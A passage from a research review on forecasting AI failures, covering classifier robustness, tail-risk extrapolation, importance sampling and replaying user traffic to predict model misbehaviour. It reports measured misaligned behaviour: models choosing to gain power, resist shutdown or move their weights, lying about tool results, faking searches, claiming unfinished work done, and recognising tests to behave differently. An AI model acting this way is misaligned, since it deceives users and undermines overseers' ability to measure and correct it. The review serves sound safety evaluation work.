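| The same wildlife shift, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moves it along the line and seldom off it. The satellite result is particularly relevant to intermediate measures because the researchers scored models by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. This is stricter than averaging over all regions, yet the trend was still almost perfectly straight.

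The trend does not always hold. One exception is detecting tumour cells in tissue samples from a hospital not seen in training. The new hospital stains and photographs its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and stronger data augmentation reduced but did not eliminate it. Results on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise also departed from the trend.

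Ordinary accuracy can even be negatively correlated with accuracy under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with nuisance features (input details irrelevant to the right answer) can cause this. They also prove a lower bound on the error under shift for linear classifiers. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) claims in its title that the negative correlation sometimes occurs in real data.

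These exceptions matter more for robustness measures than the successes do. On ImageNetV2, even a perfect robustness measure could improve the ranking only slightly. In the hospital example, ordinary accuracy can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that is right 95% of the time, so a measure that could distinguish them would be very valuable. None of these results shows whether a tail measure would distinguish them.

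The strength of the shift also affects the ranking. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage at one strength may disappear under a slightly stronger shift of the same type, even for large pretrained models. A model that does better than its rival at the tested strength may do much worse at the strength where it performs worst. This supports testing several strengths and looking at the worst results as well as the average. However, the paper is about how unpredictable models are across strengths, and an operator who knows which strengths occur in use would still weight them by frequency.

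### Newer networks and vision-language models

By 2025 the available networks were more varied. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 of them, including vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. These models classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best, without training on ImageNet's labels.

Hesse and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on the altered or shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Across the 326 networks, most of the qualities they measured improved together, but robustness to attacks had no statistically significant correlation with robustness to new domains. This agrees with the earlier results on ImageNetV2.

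The outcome only partly reflects natural shifts, because three of the five sets of "new domains" consist of altered images (outlines, silhouettes, and photographs with their textures replaced). The other two, renditions and sketches, are natural in the sense used by Taori and colleagues. Dividing by ordinary accuracy only roughly adjusts for it, and the more accurate networks tended to have higher ratios.

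Comparisons between matched networks are more informative. In 11 networks, adversarial training raised the share of accuracy kept under attack from 12% to 52%. The share kept on new domains rose from 60% to 63%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and ordinary accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Multiplying the averages gives about 49% accuracy on new domains for the ordinary networks and 47% for the adversarially trained ones, so the adversarially trained networks kept a slightly larger share of their accuracy but were slightly less accurate on new domains, as earlier networks were on video.

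Vision-language training had a far larger effect, which synthetic tests would have missed:

| Average of 24 matched networks | Standard | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 81% | 74% |
| Share kept under attack | 18% | 10% |
| Share kept on corruptions | 62% | 60% |
| Share kept on new domains | 56% | 100% |

The standard networks had better ordinary accuracy, corruption scores and attack scores than the vision-language networks. But on the new domains, the vision-language networks lost no accuracy on average, scoring roughly 74% compared with 45% for the standard networks.

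A likely reason is that their training data, which came from the web, already included many sketches and paintings. The same problem affects earlier results. In the study by Hendrycks and colleagues, training on about a billion Instagram pictures, which probably included many renditions, reduced one network's error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language networks also beat other networks trained on similarly large data sets, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

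Whether a network recognizes a sketch of a dog depends largely on whether it has learned from sketches. This is a problem for all the measures that start from a fixed photograph and disturb it. Random disturbances within a norm ball don't turn the photograph into a sketch, so no rule for aggregating the results can measure how well the network recognizes sketches.

### Intermediate measures remain untested here

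Taori, Hendrycks, Laugros, Miller, Hesse and their colleagues did not score any classifier by a q-norm, by quantile accuracy or by the mean of its worst tail in their large studies. The closest measures they used, worst-frame accuracy and worst-region accuracy, were outcomes rather than predictors. These studies therefore neither directly support nor directly refute the claim that intermediate measures predict natural failures better than the mean or the maximum.

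Testing this would not need much new work, because Taori and colleagues published their testbed of a billion predictions, which covers 38 corruptions at five severities. Researchers could combine the results for each photograph in several ways (the mean, the share of photographs that fail on more than 10% of corruptions, the mean of the worst tenth, and the worst single result) and see which best predicts effective robustness on natural photographs.

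Networks trained to resist attacks are also easy to obtain. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) offers more than 80 robust models through one software library, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) describes a benchmark that covers both attacks and naturally shifted photographs. Robust and ordinary networks together would give a wide enough range of scores to distinguish the measures.

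The result would depend heavily on the choice of natural test set. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy explains nearly all the differences between models' accuracy, so none of the aggregation rules would probably add much. Tissue samples from a new hospital would be a better test, because models that perform alike on the original test data range from chance to near-perfect accuracy on these samples. The disturbances would have to include changes in staining and image capture, or the test would repeat the mistake of judging an aggregation rule on inputs that have little to do with the failures.

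## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test without failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that N independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)^N. That chance drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/N, so 3/N is the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate after N tests without a failure. After 1,000 such tests the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

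*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident that releasing the car was worthwhile.

Changing the aggregation rule doesn't help when all 1,000 tests pass, because the mean, quantiles and maximum of 1,000 zeros are all zero. The tester needs more information than whether each test failed, such as how close each query came to failing. A search that finds failures faster than chance also helps, provided the tester can then work out how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

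### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measure how close each query came by its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Rank the queries by p. The top 1/n quantile is the value that a share 1/n of queries reach or exceed, so it indicates roughly how risky the worst of n queries will be.
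3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

In a hypothetical test, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. These probabilities correspond to scores of −1.93 and −1.53, so a tenfold increase in queries raises the score by about 0.41.

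| Number of queries | Score | Top quantile of the elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% (forecast) |

Converting to scores keeps the forecasts below 100%. Without this step, a tester who extrapolated the tenfold growth from 0.1% to 1% would forecast 10% at 10,000 queries and 100% at 100,000.

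Extending the line magnifies small errors at the top of the test set. If the value at 1,000 queries were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 29%, and if it were 0.5%, the forecast would be 4%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but does not remove it, and Jones and colleagues list it as a limitation.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. If the scores belong to one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel family by analogy with training. A language model's loss falls along a straight line on logarithmic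 axes as developers train it with more computing power, and picking the riskiest of more and more queries is also a kind of optimization. The analogy makes the line plausible, but whether it holds for a particular behaviour has to be checked against data.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the invented example, this is about 13% for 100,000 queries.
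- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The line in the example reaches 50% at about 47 million queries, so about 1 query in 47 million would cause the failure more often than not.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response. They estimate it by simulation, drawing most queries from the measured values and the rarest ones from the line.

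Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is modest. If the line in the example held for all queries, the average elicitation probability would be about 7 in 100,000, so 100,000 uses would produce about seven failures. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Worst-query risk matters more when an opponent can send the same request repeatedly, a case covered in a later section.

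### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested two Claude models and their base versions on the generated requests about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. Sampling thousands of responses to every request would have taken a lot of compute, so for most forecasts Jones and colleagues defined the elicitation probability as the model's probability of writing one fixed sentence that contained a harmful answer. They could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating any responses. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one informative keyword in that sentence.

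The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to the scores of all test queries and estimates the extremes from that curve. Both methods start from the same elicitation probabilities, so the comparison shows whether using the top ten queries forecasts extremes better than using the whole set.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
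| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average log error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was better on every row, but its errors were still large. A log error of 1.7 means a factor of 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. If 72% of forecasts were that close and the average log error was 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method is therefore usually accurate to within about a factor of ten but sometimes badly wrong, and Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimate to help a developer tell which case applies.

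The absolute errors were all below 0.02, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence was usually tiny.

The 34% figure shows that the line tends to overestimate risk. Even a perfect forecast of the top 1/n quantile would be lower than the riskiest of n queries about 63% of the time, because all n queries fall below that quantile only 37% of the time. A developer worried about missed failures would prefer overestimates to underestimates. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grows as the forecast extrapolates further.

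The methods differ most in forecasting behaviour frequency, where the line was off by a factor of about 6 and the log-normal method by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. Forecasting a frequency requires finding where the quantile crosses a threshold. A curve that rises slightly too slowly crosses the threshold far too late, which makes the failure appear thousands of times rarer than it is.

A larger test set improved the line's forecasts more than the log-normal method's. For forecasts of worst-query risk in 10,000 queries, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the log error from 2.15 to 1.29 for the line, but only from 2.10 to 2.03 for the log-normal method.

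### Sampled responses and misaligned actions

A fixed sentence is only one of many ways to give a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing the relevant keyword. The line's forecasts of worst-query risk had a log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 when the highest elicitation probability in the test set was used as the forecast, so the line predicted much of the increase from test to deployment. When a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, the line's forecast was above 50% in 75% of cases.

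This is better evidence than the fixed-sentence results because the model actually produced the text, but the largest deployment had only 10,000 queries. The keyword is also a crude measure, since a response can contain the right word without giving usable instructions.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model for a purpose such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action: gaining power, resisting shutdown, or moving its weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose that answer.

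On individual questions, the line had a log error of 0.06 for worst-query risk, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. For behaviour frequency, the errors were 1.05 and 4.10.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one score for each system prompt. The line's absolute error was then 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the log-normal method, and its log error was 0.10, compared with 0.14. So fitting the tail may add little for scores that are averages or minimums over several questions. All these results also come from short invented questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act than when it picks an answer in a quiz.

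Another experiment tested how well the forecasts ranked two models, rather than how well they predicted rates. A tester with a fixed computing budget wants to find the riskiest possible query, and can generate many queries with a model that uses little compute or fewer with one that uses more. The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so they could separate options that were far apart but were of limited use for close ones.

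For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to average the elicitation probabilities of the test queries and multiply by the number of uses. In the invented example, if the line held for all queries, about 63% of the expected failures would come from queries below the 1-in-1,000 quantile, which a test of 1,000 queries covers well. So the plain average would usually be somewhat too low but in the right range. In that case, much of the benefit comes from measuring elicitation probabilities instead of single responses, and less comes from extrapolating the tail.

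### How far the results carry over to deployment

The same generator produced both the test and the deployment queries, so the accuracy figures do not cover users who ask for different things or attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or a small beta test. The researchers hope that, for many risks, past queries resemble future ones.

The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude. Popular language models handle billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to extend a line fitted to ten points across six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but say that simulating such a deployment to check would be prohibitively expensive. They also did not compare any forecast with the logs of a released system.

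Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to an independent follow-up in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They object that the earlier work used handcrafted sentences as a stand-in for harm, and they instead estimate the probability that a judge would call a sampled response harmful. To need fewer samples, they draw responses from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often. They then use importance sampling to estimate the probability for the original model, weighting each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy.

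The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, which are failures that occur in ordinary use. It requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimates.

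Angell and colleagues also had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Some rewordings raised the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the most harmful of the 25 versions. Direct sampling at that scale could not confirm the smaller estimate, but it agreed with the high ones.

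This makes the assumption of matching distributions harder to satisfy. A test set with one careful wording of each request covers the right topics but can still miss the phrasings that account for most of the risk. A test set built from real usage would include many phrasings, but only those that past users tried.

Angell and colleagues randomly split the 7,725 rewordings, using 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment. They used the evaluation queries to predict the chance that the riskiest deployment query would exceed a given threshold, and report that the predictions were reliable. This supports forecasting from measured elicitation probabilities on other models and with a better definition of harm. However, the experiment is a weak test of extrapolation, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and rewordings of the same request could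 appear in both.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the same line fit for a different purpose. It trains a model so that its rarest, riskiest tasks fall closer to the line, and follows a training signal only when that would lower the risk on that task. If this works, a developer would get a system whose failures are easier to forecast, but it would not improve forecasts for existing systems. The earlier results on image classifiers are a reason for caution, because training for a measure can weaken its connection with failures outside the test.

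### Searching for failures and correcting for how often they occur

Unlike extrapolation, importance sampling requires the tester to find failures, but it doesn't assume a shape for the tail. Uesato and colleagues applied importance sampling in two simulators to agents, which are systems that take a series of actions. One agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell.

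The median humanoid agent fell in about 1 of 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from versions of the same agent saved earlier in training, which failed more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation, such as the shape of the track or the initial posture. The tester then draws a batch of random situations, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

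| Median number of episodes needed | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Guided testing found failures in fewer episodes, with a median speed-up of 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Like any successful attack, a failure found this way shows that the agent can fail but not how often it will.

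A tester can estimate the rate of a rare failure by sampling risky situations more often than they naturally occur and giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose 1% of starting postures are hard, and the agent falls in 1 of 1,000 episodes that start from a hard posture and never falls otherwise. The true rate is 1 fall in 100,000 episodes, so the agent would probably not fall in 3,000 random episodes. It would fall about three times in 3,000 episodes from hard postures. Hard postures are 100 times as common in this test as in normal operation, so each fall counts as 0.01. Three falls then count as 0.03, and dividing by 3,000 episodes gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

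Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each approach needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. The guided estimate needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the reductions for finding a single failure, because a good rate estimate has to cover every kind of failure, not only the easiest to find.

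Better estimates also produced better rankings. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not tell those 36 apart. The agent selected using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

The guided estimate is an average-case measure. The tester searches for failures much as an attacker would, but the estimate is the mean failure rate across situations, weighted by how often they naturally occur. For ordinary use, this result supports estimating the mean more efficiently rather than replacing it with an intermediate measure.

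The reduction in testing depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the network wrongly rates a situation as safe, the test will seldom include it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. They also knew exactly how often each situation naturally occurs, because the simulator generated the situations. A company testing a real car would have to estimate how often each road condition occurs.

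### Estimating probabilities down to one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a language model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. The tests used small models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton obtained the true rates by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The target tokens had rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually miss the target.

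Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token likely and correcting for how rare those inputs were. Other methods recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for failures. They fitted a distribution to the activations and calculated how often that distribution would produce the target. The best of these methods splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns n recorded samples into n² artificial ones.

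Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, but Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach because a search for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The search would find nothing, but one could still estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

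Wu and Hilton's setting is far from deployment. The inputs consisted of independently drawn tokens, the models always chose their most likely next token, and each failure was a single token. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one specific token could block it. Their failure rates also differ from the others in this section in what is random. Wu and Hilton sample the input but not the response, Angell and colleagues sample the response to a fixed input, and Jones and colleagues sample both.

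*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) extends the estimates from single tokens to whole responses, using methods that physicists developed for rare events in simulated molecules. Dorman and colleagues estimate how often a very small model that writes children's stories produces text that is hard to read, which is not a safety failure. They suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues.

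A later test on the benchmark Wu and Hilton used changed the ranking of the methods. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero. They had therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer who knew the true rates would not need the estimates. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

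The original score is far from neutral on this point. For a true rate p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that reaches a rare outcome through a series of less rare steps. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the activation method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably choose the activation method even though it is less accurate, but a developer deciding where to spend a limited auditing budget would waste money on its false alarms.

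## Forecasting common failures by replaying real user traffic

A developer can measure a failure that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies without extrapolating, by counting it in a large enough sample of realistic conversations. It is hard to get that sample before anyone has used the new model. Williams and colleagues got one by replaying past ChatGPT conversations, and after release they compared their forecasts with logs of real use. The studies of image classifiers and of rare failures did not include this check.

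### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automatic audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
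4. Have an automatic grader label each reply for every tracked failure. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The data consisted of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was the starting point, so there were forecasts for the three later releases. The 20 tracked failures were 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool. With GPT-5.4, their rates in real use ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

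Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, because the real rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were already available when Williams and colleagues made those forecasts. They publicly registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

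### Comparison with prompts that had caused failures

OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set of difficult prompts, which are real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with replayed traffic on the nine kinds of disallowed content that both methods cover. Over three releases, there were 27 cases in which a failure became more or less common. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the direction of the change, counted from their published results.

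| Cases | Number | Replay correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Replay was clearly better when the rate changed substantially, but the gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five cases. Three of those involve extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the difficult prompts, so the prompts always predicted no change, which counts as wrong. When the change was small, neither method did much better than guessing.

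The next table compares forecasts of the rate itself for GPT-5.4. The difficult-prompt forecasts use the line-fitting method described earlier, with one line for each failure. Calculator hacking means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | Real rate | Replay | Difficult prompts | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
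| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | none | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | none | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | none | 11.0 |

The first row shows how a set of hard cases can mislead. The failure rate on difficult prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, so the fitted line predicted that this failure would almost disappear in real use, but its rate there barely changed. GPT-5.4 avoided its predecessors' mistakes on those prompts but still made mistakes on others.

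Scores on difficult prompts can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety score for hateful content drops from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translation.

Replay gave better rate forecasts than the difficult prompts for six of the nine failures, and the average advantage had a p-value of 0.047. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts registered before release and 0.006 for the revised ones. Williams and colleagues then found an error that had made the difficult-prompt forecasts look worse than they were, and correcting it gave 0.047. They had already seen the outcomes by then, and say the result should not count as confirmatory.

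### Why "nothing changes" did as well

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay had a small median error, a factor of 1.5. Despite this and the correlation of 0.91, replay did no better overall than the "nothing changes" forecast (p = 0.66).

A few failures largely determined this result. The formal test uses a likelihood score, which gives more weight to errors about common failures than to equally large relative errors about rare ones. Replay gained the most on lying about tools, where it forecast a threefold increase almost exactly, and lost the most on fabricated facts, where its forecast was 2.5 times too low. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the average favour replay, while excluding lying about tools would have more than doubled replay's disadvantage. Twenty failures and one blind release are too few to show that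 either forecast is generally better.

Measurement problems may also have affected the fabricated-facts category. OpenAI later suspected that removing personal details from the logs causes false alarms in this category, possibly more for some models than others.

Replay underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold, while the previous model's rate was only about three times too low. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after the release. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference from the logged rates must come from the test environment or from chance. Most of the largest errors remained. If the environment had matched production perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

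They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves users, and they have since changed that. This is encouraging, because a developer can fix software more easily than predict what users will ask. However, the factor of 2.5 is the error that would have remained in one release, so future errors could be larger.

Part of the error may be unavoidable, because the real rates aren't constant. They typically varied more between weeks within one release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes occurred between releases. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, since older ones resemble future use less.

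OpenAI has kept using the method, but later evidence on its accuracy is thin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2, which it measured by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. This figure shows how well the test environment reproduces production and leaves out any error from changes in what users ask. The earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 should have provided a second real test, but OpenAI says it had since changed the simulation too much to check them fairly.

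To limit the effect of bias in the simulation, OpenAI now compares one simulation with another instead of with logged rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. If the simulation underestimates the rates for both models by the same factor, the predicted percentage change is still right. The bias doesn't cancel if the environment suppresses a failure in only one of the models.

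### Two averages over different inputs

The replay score and the difficult-prompt score are both means. Replay averages over a random sample of recent conversations, while the difficult-prompt score averages over messages selected because earlier models had failed on them. From replay's better forecasts, we can therefore learn a lot about the choice of inputs but almost nothing about whether averaging forecasts failures better than a harsher aggregation rule.

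The difficult prompts are those on which older systems did worst, and they don't correspond to any fixed share of traffic. They therefore aren't a tail measure like the mean of the worst 1% (CVaR), which covers the tested system's own worst results over a known share of inputs. ImageNet-A has the same weakness. The difficult prompts aren't a worst-case measure either, because nobody searches for the input that would most damage the new model. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult prompts are not representative of average use.

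The study by Williams and colleagues doesn't include any intermediate measures, so it doesn't refute them. Researchers could test such measures directly on the same logs by having the new model write many replies to each opening instead of one. They could use the replies to estimate an elicitation probability for each opening, then compute the mean, the mean of the worst 1% and the chance of at least one failure in k tries. The mean would be hard to beat as a forecast of the logged rate, and nobody has shown on production data that a tail measure does better when users start asking for different things.

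### Public conversations instead of private logs

Because outside researchers can't replay private logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a failure 63.9% of the time.

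*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Ranking the five models separately for each failure gave an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the real order, so the public conversations captured some real differences between models, not only the difference between common and rare failures.

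Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts were worst for six failures involving tools and longer tasks, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other failures. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. Larger errors on these six failures are still plausible, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

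Outside auditors also lack access to the model's written reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the study by Williams and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

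Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

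Here, a deliberately harsh test and a sample of ordinary chat gave nearly the same ranking, which fits the redundancy objection. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly detect common flaws, such as invented facts and excessive compliance. They did not check either ranking of the companies' models against real use, and they had to use release dates to infer some of the model names in the Petri results. An OpenAI model also judged OpenAI's own products, although a second OpenAI judge ranked the models in almost the same order.

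### Tests that a model recognizes as tests

Test inputs often contain signs that they come from a test. A model may recognize these signs, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would with users. This can make any forecast based on artificial prompts unreliable, whether the tester reports a mean, a quantile or the best of k tries, because all of them summarize behaviour that may not occur in deployment.

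Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified conversations as tests or real use, and automatic monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for any reasoning about oversight.

| Share of conversations | Real use | Artificial alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
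| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

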